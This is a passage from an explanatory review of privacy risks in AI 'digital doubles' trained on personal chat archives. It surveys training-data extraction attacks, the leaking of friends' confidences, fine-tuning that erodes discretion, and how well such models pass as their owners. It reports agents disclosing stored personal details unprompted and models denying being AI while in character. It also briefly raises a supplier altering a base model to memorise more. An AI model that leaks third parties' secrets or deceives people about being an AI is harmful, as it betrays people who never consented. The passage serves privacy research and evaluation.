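Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, did compare fine-tuned models with their base models, though they studied a different type of model. A diffusion language model can fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. They fully fine-tuned one called LLaDA-8B on 10,000 Enron messages, then blanked out phone numbers and email addresses for it to fill in. It restored 0.3% of the phone numbers and 1.4% of the email addresses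 before fine-tuning, and 28.9% and 40.5% afterwards. A second diffusion model, Dream-7B, went from 0.1% to 35.8% on phone numbers. Nearly all of that ability must come from the fine-tuning, so lucky guesses seem unlikely to explain the high rates in the other Enron experiment.

Wang and Asokan also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an ordinary left-to-right model. It produced 35.9% of the email addresses from the preceding text alone. When they generated 16 candidates for each gap and used the text after the gap to choose among them, the rate rose by 14 percentage points.

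Their other results are a reason not to treat LoRA as a privacy measure. On a sample of general text, the LoRA versions of both diffusion models reproduced more passages exactly than the fully fine-tuned versions, though all the rates were below 1%. But LLaDA leaked fewer email addresses with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in the tests that compared the two.

A person who extracts a phone number in this way usually cannot look up whether it is correct, but the model's probabilities can help. Al Sahili and colleagues found that when they randomly picked one correct and one incorrect number, the model had assigned the higher probability to the correct one about 91% of the time. More elaborate methods of telling them apart worked little or no better. Someone with access to the probabilities could therefore discard many of the wrong numbers and keep the ones most likely to be real.

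### What dialogue changes

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied conversations rather than emails or hospital letters. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, they trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 8,438 dialogues in which users book restaurants, hotels and trains. At each turn, the model had to produce a structured summary of the user's request, with details such as the day, destination and number of people, before it wrote a reply. Users' details therefore became part of the text the model had to produce, much as Nadia's diagnosis does when Tom repeats it.

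When the prompt contained no part of a real dialogue, 42% of the best method's 100 top-ranked summaries matched the training data. When the researchers gave the model part of a true summary to complete, the best match rate rose above 70%, and it reached 100% for individual details. These percentages are hard to interpret because a summary counted as a match if any user in the training data had made the same request, so a request for a Friday train, for example, could match by chance. The researchers did not run the test on a model trained on other people's bookings, which would have shown how often that happens.

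Zhang and colleagues state, without testing it, that the users' own messages are not memorised because the model only uses them as context and never learns to write them. This is reasonable to expect, but Szep and colleagues studied input-only details because they did not think it was safe to assume this. Neither study measures the effect of masking, which would require training the same model on the same chats with and without it.

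The dialogue experiments suggest one way ordinary chat data may increase memorisation. A builder often turns one conversation into many training records, each containing a reply and everything before it. If a user names a price range in the first of ten turns, that detail recurs in the records for the other nine. The details that Zhang and colleagues could extract from early turns tended to recur more often in the training data. Tom may have sent Nadia's door code only once, but if the builder also computes the loss on the earlier messages in each record, the model could be trained many times to predict it. The columns for several copies in the Enron table would then be a better guide than the column for one.

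Repetition seems to matter less for details in the input. In the discharge letters, a name's frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues could extract it.

Other training choices have uneven effects. In Savine's experiments on medical texts, raising the LoRA rank r increased memorisation at first and then made little difference. When Szep and colleagues raised it from 8 to 64, the number of hits stayed at 40, but the number of different names rose from 17 to 23. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found that joining separate examples into long sequences greatly reduced memorisation under LoRA. It also reports substantial memorisation after 20 passes over the data. An owner who trains longer to get a better likeness may therefore make the model retain more of what friends wrote.

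### Who has the words that came before

The high extraction rates depend on having the true text before the secret. Szep and colleagues tried to do without it on the financial documents, using invented questions and examples. They recovered between about 0.7% and 1.5% of the details, compared with 11.3% using the true text. (The base model already reached 10.0% with the true text, so most of that 11.3% was not a product of fine-tuning either.)

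In private chats, the person most likely to have the preceding text is another member of the conversation, who usually has the secret too because it was the next message. The risk is greater when someone has the preceding text but not the secret. They may have left a group before the secret was sent, or joined later and seen only quoted excerpts. Nadia may have deleted a message for everyone after Tom had exported it. A screenshot may end one line too early, or an owner may train on the full archive but share a copy with the names and numbers blacked out. Wang and Asokan designed their gap-filling test for someone with such a redacted copy.

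Such an attempt can begin with little text. In the discharge letters, success rose sharply as the prompt grew from 25 to 50 tokens and then changed little. At the average message length in Guo's archive, 50 tokens are about three messages, which an acquaintance might be able to guess. For example, someone who knew that Nadia had an appointment could reconstruct "How did it go at the hospital?" without much difficulty. Invented prompts worked poorly, which suggests that a rough guess would usually fail, but those prompts were generic, and a friend's guess would be much closer to the original.

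Whether a partner's words can be recovered also depends on how someone can access the model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) explains that a person with only a chat window cannot make the model finish an arbitrary sentence, because the model begins its answer after a marker that opens its own turn. A stranger using Tom's model on Telegram can write what Nadia wrote and see what the model answers as Tom, but cannot write half of Nadia's message and have the model complete it unless the model also plays Nadia. A person with the weights can have the model continue any text. The 2023 paper also showed that training a model for chat does not prevent extraction, so a chat window makes extraction harder but does not rule it out.

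Gap-filling models may remove part of that obstacle. Wang and Asokan gave their diffusion models an assistant's reply and had them fill in the user's prompt. LLaDA reproduced the prompt exactly in 3.4% of cases and Dream in 1.8%, though some prompts may have been easy to infer from the replies. Someone with only Tom's side of a conversation could use a personal model of this type to try to recover Nadia's. The training loss in this experiment covered both sides, so the results don't establish what would happen if the builder masked Nadia's messages out of the loss.

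Owners must also trust whoever supplied the base model. A supplier could in principle alter a model before publishing it so that it retains more of the data people later train it on, and an owner who downloaded it would have no obvious way to notice. None of the experiments described here tested such a model.

None of these studies used real personal chats either. The Enron emails come closest, but they are office messages. Phone numbers and email addresses are the easiest secrets to test for, but a partner may care far more about an affair, a debt or a diagnosis. People mention these in ordinary words, over several messages, and often without naming them. An exact-match test would miss output that reveals an affair in different words, while a looser test would produce more false alarms.

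An owner could measure part of this without revealing anyone's secrets. Tom could plant random door codes in Nadia's side of a copy of his archive and train two models, one with the loss on both speakers and another with her messages masked. He would then calculate the exposure of each code. A third model, trained without the codes, would show the exposure to expect by chance. Each training run would cost a few dollars. The experiment would show how well masking protects a code that only Nadia wrote, but not how well it protects a secret of hers that Tom mentioned in his reply.

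## Does the model keep a partner's confidences when it talks to other people?

A digital double can reveal a partner's secret without anyone trying to extract it. Suppose Tom knows that Nadia has MS and hasn't told anyone at work. He wouldn't mention it to Ben, who works with her. But a double built from Tom's message archive, which includes his chats with both of them, may answer Ben with something Nadia said.

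Much of the research on leaks from AI agents (programs that use a language model to act for someone) concerns attackers. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that sensitive information can also leak when a user makes an ordinary request. Several benchmarks now measure these accidental leaks. Most follow contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where it was shared. Most also test general assistants with information about invented people.

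### How Nadia's secret could reach Ben

Suppose Ben writes to Tom's double, "is nadia ok? she's missed three fridays in a row".

If Tom fine-tuned the double without adding retrieval, its prompt contains Ben's message and an instruction to answer as Tom, so Nadia's diagnosis can come only from the weights. Tom once wrote "oh nadia. my aunt has had MS for 20 years", and training on that reply made "MS" slightly more likely in messages about Nadia. The double might write "it's the MS, she's having a rough month", but it might also write "think she's just busy" or invent a bad back. A single mention in a long archive probably has little effect, since extraction worked poorly without the exact preceding text, and Ben's question differs from the text that preceded Tom's reply. The risk should grow if Tom and Nadia discussed her illness for months.

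The training data rarely shows when Tom was being discreet. If he told Ben that Nadia was "just busy", the record contains his answer but no sign that he was holding something back. Each record's instruction names the person Tom was writing to, which may help the model mention the diagnosis only in chats with Nadia. None of the studies described here tests how well this works.

In a retrieval system, the hospital conversation closely matches Ben's question, so the program pastes it into the prompt, including the words "it's MS. haven't told anyone at work yet". Whether Ben learns of the diagnosis then depends on how the model handles the passage. Nadia's remark about work should help keep it private, but the program may have split the chat between the diagnosis and the remark, and the model may have no information that Ben is her colleague. The system in the Personal Imitation Game searched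 all the processed conversations this way, whoever the double was talking to.

A builder who combines the two methods puts the secret in the prompt and also changes the model that handles it. A reply can reveal the diagnosis without mentioning it. For example, Ben may guess it from "Let's pick somewhere with a lift, she gets tired."

### How other people become involved

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed around one user and found five routes by which they affect other people:

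- several people use the same assistant;
- an assistant writes to or negotiates with others for its user;
- separate users' data pass through a common system, such as a shared memory;
- a user's messages and files contain information about others;
- microphones or cameras pick up people nearby.

Ben is affected because the double writes to him, while Nadia and Tom's aunt are affected because the archive contains information about them. Researchers have paid much less attention to people in Nadia's position, who account for only 8 of the 123 entries in which the reviewers recorded how someone was involved. Information crossing from one person's setting into another's was the most common type of risk, with 52 of 118 cases, though in 16 of those the original researchers argued for the risk without demonstrating it. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often any of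 it happens.

One of the reviewed papers, Kim and Lee's *Your Permission Leaks My Data* (2026), is about people like Nadia. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, an agent with access to messages, email, calendars and documents can combine scattered details into sensitive inferences about people the user knows. Even if Nadia had never told Tom her diagnosis, his double could infer it from a cancelled dinner, a question about parking at a neurology clinic and a calendar entry for a lift home. She would have had no reason to think she had confided anything.

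The review also describes assistants that attribute one person's information to another. A double that made this mistake could tell Ben that the wrong friend had MS.

A confidence leaked in a group chat reaches everyone in it. According to the review, *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that models leak more in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one chats. Leakage might be worse with several doubles in one group, since *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) found that agents were eight times more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another agent do so. Explicit privacy instructions helped, but leakage stayed above 37.8%.

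Agents can also disclose remembered details to outsiders without being asked. In a small demonstration in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Google's Gemini sent emails for a user whose personal details it had stored from earlier conversations. It disclosed 71% of those details to outside recipients at least once, and the overall leakage rate was 31.9%. None of the details appeared in the conversation that led to the email. Most were about the user, but they included family members' names and an account of a family estrangement, which also concern other people.

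### Fine-tuning can weaken a model's discretion

In January 2026 Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model much worse at judging what to share. Their main test was PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios. The model receives a user's details and a record of the steps an agent has taken, and has to choose between an appropriate action and one that discloses too much. The researchers measured the relative change in accuracy:

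Δ = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy before) / accuracy before

They first wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful answers. In one answer, the assistant looked through the user's emails and files whenever they seemed relevant, and in the other it asked permission first. Neither answer contained a privacy violation. Training six models on the answers in which the assistant did not ask reduced their accuracy on PrivacyLens by an average of 70.2%, and by 98.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Training on the answers in which it asked first changed accuracy by less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

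Existing datasets had smaller effects. The table shows the relative change for two OpenAI models. In the tests on emotional conversations and customer support, each model made one training pass through 3,000 examples.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | −20.4% | −24.3% |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details added | −22.1% | −33.3% |
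| The same, with demographic and financial details added | −24.2% | −28.5% |
| Customer support | −18.9% | −17.1% |
| Program code that prints its internal variables | −18.8% | −20.2% |

A 24.3% drop would take a model from 90 correct choices in 100 scenarios to about 68. School mathematics problems, used as a control, had no measurable effect.

Goel and colleagues also looked for the training examples that did the most damage, using the open model Llama 3 8B. These tended to be first-person accounts of feelings and experiences, developed over several turns and met with sympathy. Detached, businesslike exchanges had the opposite effect, even when they contained personal facts. Message archives are full of the damaging kind of conversation, such as Tom's reply to Nadia. This is the best reason to expect the result to apply to personal models, but the researchers trained assistants on public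 or synthetic datasets, and none of those assistants imitated a particular person.

An owner might not notice the damage, because checking that a double sounds right and refuses dangerous requests doesn't test whether it keeps confidences. The models trained on emotional conversations and customer support scored within 2% of their earlier results on a test of harmful requests, and their general knowledge stayed about the same or improved.

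Retrieval seems to avoid this problem. When the researchers put 32 to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt, without any training, they found no significant loss of discretion. Tom's retrieval system should therefore handle confidences about as well as its base model does, though it will have many more of them in its prompt.

### Does the model recognise that the secret is Nadia's?

In PrivacyLens scenarios, the sensitive information usually belongs to one person. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) rewrote the scenarios for *IDP-Bench* to test interdependent privacy, where one person's choices determine how private another person's information stays. The 97 invented scenarios involve material such as group chats, contact lists and shared photos. In each, someone has information about several people and receives a vague instruction to share something. Eight models answer nine questions,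 each in five wordings, and two of the models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, grade all the answers.

Six of the eight models recognised in more than 90% of cases that the information belonged to several people. The models did worse at naming the other people affected. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, at 80%, and the other seven scored below about 74%. When asked whether sharing would be appropriate, the two largest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered correctly in 91–96% of cases. The version with seven billion weights, the size WeClone fine-tunes by default, did so in only 60–63%, although it had recognised shared ownership in about 97%. A small model can apparently recognise that a chat also belongs to Nadia and still fail to identify that Tom shouldn't pass it on.

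The high scores may overstate the models' abilities. The right answer was always yes on ownership and no on appropriateness, so a model that refused to share anything would get full marks on appropriateness. The benchmark cannot distinguish such a model from one that understands when Nadia would mind. It also tests only judgements and never has the model send a message. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work with PrivacyLens in which good answers to privacy questions did not reliably predict how a model behaved when it carried out a task. The eight models are also old, though small open models are still a cheap choice for someone training at home.

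### What a reply gives away without stating it

Newer models are better at leaving out the secret itself. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a recipient could still guess it. The researchers gave five recent models the invented memories of ten people, with records pointing to one of ten sensitive attributes, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, travel, meals and meetings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the reply and guessed the writer's private attribute.

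Some guesses would be right by luck, so the researchers repeated each test with the sensitive records removed and subtracted the result:

inferred leakage = P(correct guess | records included) − P(correct guess | records removed)

They sampled five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. They scored only tasks the model could complete without using the sensitive information. The table shows the share of cases in which a reply named the attribute, and the inferred leakage when the recipient had one guess. The "privacy prompt" was an instruction not to overshare.

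| Model | Named | Inferred | Named, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy prompt almost eliminated open disclosure in most of the models with little loss in task performance, but many replies still contained clues to a health condition. Asking for a low-sodium meal suggested high blood pressure, and asking for a fridge for medication suggested diabetes. Deleting the name of the condition from the records barely helped. With the privacy prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol's inferred leakage was 21.0% with the original records and 20.6% with the condition names deleted. If Tom blocked the word "MS" but left in Nadia's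 symptoms and appointments, he should not expect this to protect her much.

These percentages describe the user's own secrets, so they do not measure the chance that Tom's double will expose Nadia. Health and religion also come up more often in travel and meal bookings than in most chats. But Ben has already noticed Nadia's absences, so he needs a smaller hint than a stranger would, and a double that writes to him for months has many more than five chances to give him one.

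### The one test on a real archive

Evidence from agents in everyday use is scarce. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) studied agents that ordinary people had deployed and found that their output reflected their owners' circumstances beyond what the owners had configured. The privacy concern it raises is again about the owner's information.

In The Personal Imitation Game, a person's friends talked with an AI double built from that person's real private chats, and the facilitator recorded no leak of other people's information. The AI played only 30 games of at most ten minutes each. If 9% of such games produced a leak, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 30. The players were discussing how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum, so they had little reason to ask about a mutual friend. There was also less to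 leak because sensitive conversations and senders' names had already been removed.

The system also made little use of what it retrieved. Wellyanto and colleagues found that it rarely used facts about the author's life, even when the message history contained them. In one game, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the friend questioning him had been for a bachelor party. The system was given the same exchange but did not mention the city. A better double would bring up shared memories more often, including some that belong to other people.

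The facilitator could not have caught everything either, because only the lead author had read his friends' messages. In 20 of the 30 games, he was busy playing against his double in two chats at once. A facilitator could stop the game at a friend's name, but would have had trouble recognising something a friend had told him in confidence when the double rephrased it.

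## How well can the model pass for its owner, or for the owner's friends?

In the largest of three tests, people who knew the owner mistook a fine-tuned model for the owner in 44% of short chats. They recognised the real owner as human in 71%. Owners have also reported good imitations of their conversation partners, but there appears to be no published test in which a partner's own friends judged such an imitation.

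Imitating a particular person is harder than seeming human. Wellyanto and colleagues cite Jones and Bergen's version of the Turing test, in which judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. Those judges only had to decide which player was human, while a friend also expects the person's usual spelling, jokes, opinions and memories.

### Three-minute chats with people who know the owner

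For *IMPersona*, Shi and colleagues built models of 12 people and recruited 114 judges, each of whom knew someone being imitated. A judge chatted for three minutes with either the person or a model, then rated their chat partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human"). The judges knew the purpose of the study and learned the right answer after every chat. The researchers timed each model's messages to match the typing speed of the person it imitated, so that its speed wouldn't give it away.

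Each chat started from one of 120 topics. Some topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, mainly tested style, and others, such as a favourite holiday, required personal knowledge.

The fine-tuned models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with LoRA on the person's replies. Most also had a memory, which a language model built by summarising the person's old chats and then grouping the summaries into broader ones. During a conversation, a program retrieved the summaries that seemed relevant. The prompted models had the same type of memory and one excerpt from a real chat to imitate.

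| Who was typing | Chats | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 285 | 70.5% |
| Llama, full archive, with memory | 108 | 44.4% |
| Llama, full archive, no memory | 93 | 42.1% |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 111 | 35.1% |
| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25.0% |
| o1, prompted | 90 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5.4% |

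A perfect imitation would score about 70% on this test, because the judges mistook real people for AI in nearly three out of ten chats. The best model fell 26 percentage points short, much more than sampling error would explain.

More training examples clearly helped, but the benefit of memory is uncertain. Memory raised the pass rate by two points, well within the margin of error. With memory, ratings rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics and fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on general topics, but either change could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues noticed that models sometimes inserted details from memory into conversations where they didn't belong.

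The gap between fine-tuning and prompting is large, but the fine-tuned models also had far more material to learn the person's style from. They had 500 examples, 4,000, or a full archive averaging about 13,000, while the prompted models had 15 to 38 messages. A prompted model with a much longer sample might have done better.

An invented detail did not always expose a model. One model told a judge that its first big purchase was a 4K camera, which it later sold. The judge couldn't remember the friend being interested in photography but still gave the chat a 6 because the style was right. Friends don't know everything about each other, so they may accept a false memory if it sounds plausible.

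Most judges were computer science students in their early twenties. Shi and colleagues suspect that people with less experience of AI would be easier to fool, but they did not test this.

### Friends and strangers rank the same replies

The *Individual Turing Test* compared friends with strangers. Guo and colleagues put 60 questions, half about everyday life and half about opinions, to the volunteer whose ten-year archive they had used. Five systems based on the small Qwen2.5 7B model answered the same questions. One used LoRA alone, two looked up old messages or stored memories without fine-tuning, and two combined LoRA with one of these lookup methods.

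The judges ranked the replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who received only a basic profile covering education, work and demographics.

The friends put the volunteer's own reply first more often than any system's. The volunteer's replies beat those of even the best system, which combined LoRA with stored memories (p = 0.006, meaning that a result this lopsided would occur about six times in a thousand if the two were equally convincing). The strangers preferred the replies of a system with stored memories and no fine-tuning to the volunteer's own (p = 0.00000005).

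The friends ranked the systems without fine-tuning lowest, although that type had done best with strangers. The strangers couldn't recognise the volunteer's voice and may have just rewarded fuller answers. When the friends compared systems head-to-head, retrieval with LoRA beat retrieval alone 69% of the time and LoRA alone 61%.

In one example, LoRA alone produced a reply that sounded like chat but contained no opinion, while LoRA combined with stored memories produced the volunteer's view in a plausible voice. Asked to choose between big cities and a slower life in smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities. The LoRA-only reply was that it was a tough question and both had their appeal, followed by a question about what the other person thought. The reply with stored memories was that small cities were too slow.

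When Guo and colleagues extended the system's memory from the latest year of messages to the latest ten, the overlap between its replies and the volunteer's real ones grew until about the eighth year, then levelled off. Messages from a decade ago may show how someone used to write. The text comparison was automatic, so it is unclear whether friends would notice the difference.

The p-values overstate the evidence because the tests treat every ranking as independent, although only 12 people made all the rankings and each person's tastes were probably consistent. The study also covers only one volunteer, and the judges saw single replies, so they could not ask follow-up questions.

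### The model against a friend who imitates the owner

A 44% pass rate would be more impressive if the owner's friends could do no better at impersonating the owner. The Personal Imitation Game compares the model with those friends. The judge chats with two players at once, one supposed to be a particular friend of the judge and the other an impostor, and has to pick the friend.

Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game without any AI. Ten groups of three friends played 30 rounds, and the judges chose correctly in 17, little better than chance. The rules made recognition hard because the players had to discuss a set topic, and anyone who asked unrelated personal questions, such as what the judge had given the friend for a birthday, could lose the round's prize.

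The researchers then recruited ten pairs of the lead author's friends, who did not know that an AI would take part. In ten games, the AI and one friend each imitated the author while the other friend judged which was him. The judges chose the AI in seven of these games. In another 20 games, the AI competed against the author himself, and the judges chose him in 13.

Neither result differs reliably from chance. If every judge guessed at random, the probability of a split at least as uneven as k to n − k, in either direction, would be

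p = 2 × Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) / 2ⁿ

where n is the number of games, k is the larger share and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j games out of n. For 7 out of 10, p is 0.34, and for 13 out of 20 it is 0.26. By the usual standard of p below 0.05, the judges would have had to agree in at least 9 of the 10 games or 15 of the 20.

When the AI is compared with a friend, a rate of 50% would show that it was as convincing as the friend, but when it is compared with the author, 50% would mean that his friends could not tell the two apart. The true rate at which they would pick the author could be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the imitation could be perfect or fairly poor. If the true rate is 65%, a study would need roughly 90 games to have a good chance of showing that it is above 50%.

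The design makes the 20 games against the author harder to interpret. He was answering two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself. His friends had also read the AI's messages in an earlier round, and half had spent that round imitating him. That experience could have helped them spot the AI later, or taught them to accept its writing as his.

When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. The other 14 had not, so any of them who picked the right player may have thought they were rejecting a friend's bad impression.

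### What gives the model away

| | *IMPersona* | *Individual Turing Test* | Personal Imitation Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People imitated | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Judges of the models | 114 acquaintances | 7 friends, 5 strangers | 20 friends |
| What they judged | One chat partner at a time | Single replies | Two players in a live chat |
| Main method | LoRA with memory | LoRA, retrieval, and both | Retrieval only |
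| Did judges expect an AI? | Yes | Not stated | No |

The percentages from these tests aren't comparable, but the judges' comments across them show that prompted models tend to overdo the person's style. In the Personal Imitation Game, friends complained of too many emojis and of three messages in the same format that began "Yo bruh". The AI also wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, though the author usually saves it for the end. In *IMPersona*, Claude used the right abbreviations, but one judge spotted it because it showed "way too much enthusiasm".

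A model that exaggerates its owner's style can still pass for the owner. Five of the seven judges who chose the AI over the real author said they had relied on style. A friend may take a familiar phrase as proof that the owner is writing, and become suspicious only when the model repeats it.

The AI was also too agreeable. When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't react, though the author would have pushed back. Wellyanto and colleagues note that their prompt may have caused this, since it told the model to stay on topic. Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *REALTALK*, which compared three weeks of real messaging with conversations written by language models. The models were excessively sympathetic and mostly positive, while real people showed a wider range of emotion.

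Shi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject or switched opinions mid-conversation. People often text about things that have just happened outside the chat, so a model trained on their messages may learn to raise new subjects even when nothing has happened.

It is unclear whether close friends are the hardest to fool. In *IMPersona*, how often judges texted the person helped predict whether they spotted the model, and close friends and even siblings had trouble if they rarely texted. A colleague who messages the owner every day might therefore be harder to fool than a brother who usually phones. Experience with AI also helped judges, but the type of model mattered more than anything about the judge. In the Personal Imitation Game, closeness did not predict the judges' choices, though the samples were too small to rule out an effect.

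The most reliable way to catch a model in *IMPersona* was to ask about the present, such as where the person was or what happened in the Super Bowl halftime show. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character. Many assistants can now search the web, so the Super Bowl question may no longer work. A question about what the person can see from the window should still be hard for a model to answer, unless it has access to the owner's phone.

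The judges in all these tests were trying to identify the real person. Someone who gets a text from a friend's account normally has no reason to doubt who sent it, so Wellyanto and colleagues expect imitations to pass more easily in everyday life. But the live chats lasted ten minutes at most, and a friend who wrote to a digital double for weeks would have many more chances to notice a mistake.

### Newer models

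The most successful models in these tests date from 2024. Language models have become much more capable in general since then, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at impersonating a particular person.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, specifically to be mistaken for individual people. It first learned from real replies in the ordinary way. Then it wrote several replies to each message, and a much larger model compared them with what the person had written. The larger model gave a score s from 1, if the person's reply seemed more authentic, to 7, if the imitation did. The training reward was

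r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The reward stops rising at a score of 5. Without that limit, the model had learned to overdo the style, writing replies that the judging model scored as more authentic than the real ones.

The researchers then hired 360 people online, showed them a user's earlier messages and asked which of two new replies was real. Participants picked the imitation 57% of the time, give or take five points, for messages to chatbots and 50% of the time for Reddit comments. With ordinary fine-tuning alone, the rates were 49% and 41%.

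Without such training, size made little difference. When another AI model was the judge, GPT-5 scored only slightly better than the untrained Qwen3 8B, because it tended to write long, cautious replies that read like an assistant's. This supports the finding in *IMPersona* that a small model trained on someone's messages can beat a much stronger one that has only seen a sample of them.

But the 360 judges were strangers to the people being imitated, and in Guo and colleagues' test, strangers were easier to fool. People also write differently to a chatbot than to a friend. Wang and colleagues treat the results from human judges as evidence of broad trends only, especially for Reddit.

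*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted models on tasks that included messages from Telegram users. Given someone's past messages and four possible replies, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the real one in 84% of cases and GPT-5-Chat in 77%. Both did much worse when they had to write the reply themselves, each averaging less than 1.7 out of 5 when GPT-5 rated similarity to the real one. A low score doesn't prove that a friend would notice, since a person could answer the same message in many ways. Across all the tasks, which also included social media posts and characters from novels, models were best at word choice and opinions and worst at tone and memory. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that leading models still struggled to imitate an ordinary person's style from a few samples.

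A model that sounds like its owner may still make decisions the owner wouldn't. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) tested digital doubles that rehearse a first conversation between two people. The rehearsals helped predict whether the people would like each other, but the doubles did not judge others as their owners would, and making them sound more like their owners reduced their accuracy. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a larger set of studies by Peng and colleagues, who built doubles from more than 500 survey answers per person. The doubles' later answers correlated with the person's own at only 0.20. Tom's digital double could therefore accept an invitation from Nadia that he would have declined, and leave her thinking she had made plans with him.

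There seems to be no published test in which friends judged a 2026 model fine-tuned on someone's private messages. Better base models and training that rewards being indistinguishable from the owner should both help, so the best system someone could build today would probably score higher than the 44% in *IMPersona*.

### Imitating the conversation partners

Hobbyists who trained models to imitate their friends were pleased with the results. Miller, whose model played all six members of a group chat, wrote that it "really, really nailed the voice and perspectives of my friends". It could also identify their college landlord and who each of them was dating, although Miller had added no retrieval. Edward Donner reported that his model convincingly imitated contacts with at least 1,000 messages.

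These reports show that a model can produce text its builder recognises as a friend's, but not that it could fool anyone. Miller and the friends knew they were reading a model's messages and enjoyed the joke. Miller thought that training had favoured outrageous behaviour, which is funny in a group chat but might be another form of overdone style in a serious conversation. A model that plays several people can also mix them up. Tanzer and colleagues' model, for example, attributed one friend's sister to the other.

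If Donner's threshold is roughly right, most conversation partners have written too little to be at much risk. In the archive behind the Personal Imitation Game, other people sent about 265,000 messages, so at most 265 of the 2,949 conversation partners could have sent 1,000 each. The true number must be far smaller, because a few people wrote most of the text. The people at risk are the owner's closest friends, relatives and romantic partners, who are also likely to have confided the most. A less convincing imitation needs less material. In *IMPersona*, 500 examples were enough for a 25% pass rate.

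The nearest controlled test of a model that plays a whole group used public meetings. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, fine-tuned large open models on transcripts of appeal court hearings, school board meetings and a district council, and had them simulate the participants. The researchers also trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to recognise each speaker. They asked two questions about every simulated remark:

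- Would a classifier for this speaker accept it as genuine? After fine-tuning, the answer was yes for 51–61% of remarks, compared with 26–38% for models that only had prompts.
- Would a classifier choosing among all the speakers name the right one? It did so for only 20–33%, compared with 11–20% before.

Many remarks were therefore plausible for the intended speaker but not distinctive. In the same way, someone might accept a message as Nadia's because it sounds like her group of friends. But the finding may not carry over to private chats, because officials in a meeting speak more formally and have more predictable roles than friends do, and a classifier may judge messages differently from someone who knows the sender.

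Lee and colleagues used data closer to private messages. Ten people each chatted with two partners for about three weeks. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a person's messages from one conversation and tested it on the other. Fine-tuning improved the imitation, while a model that only had the earlier dialogue in its prompt struggled. The researchers measured this automatically and did not ask the partners whether the model would have fooled them. The participants were volunteers who had signed release forms and were chatting for a study.

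This test matters for partners because people write differently to different people, and the owner's archive usually contains only what a partner wrote to the owner or to groups they share. Wellyanto and colleagues found that an early version of their system built only from the lead author's family WhatsApp messages was polite and reserved, while one built only from his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious. A model of Nadia built from Tom's archive should be most convincing to Tom and their mutual friends, and less so to her mother or her manager.

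The builder would also lack the partner's help. In *Who are you?*, the lead author gave his system a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. Basic facts about his life rarely appeared in his messages, and the model treated his Indonesian slang "ok2" as a typing error until the description explained it. Nadia would not provide any of this for a model she didn't know about, though a close friend could fill in much of it from memory.

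In a proper test, Nadia's friends would chat with either her or the model without knowing which. She would have to take part, so the researchers would need to ask her first.

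## How could such a model be used for fraud or harassment?

Someone with Tom's message archive could, without asking Nadia, build a model that writes as either of them, then use it to get money or information from people who trust them, or to harass Tom or Nadia. The studies and crime figures discussed here include no confirmed case of such fraud or harassment using a model trained on private chats. Such a case could easily go unrecorded, because a victim sees the messages but not how someone produced them. The closest evidence comes from experiments with personalised phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a link or handing over a password) and from scams that impersonate relatives.

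### What a model adds to the messages

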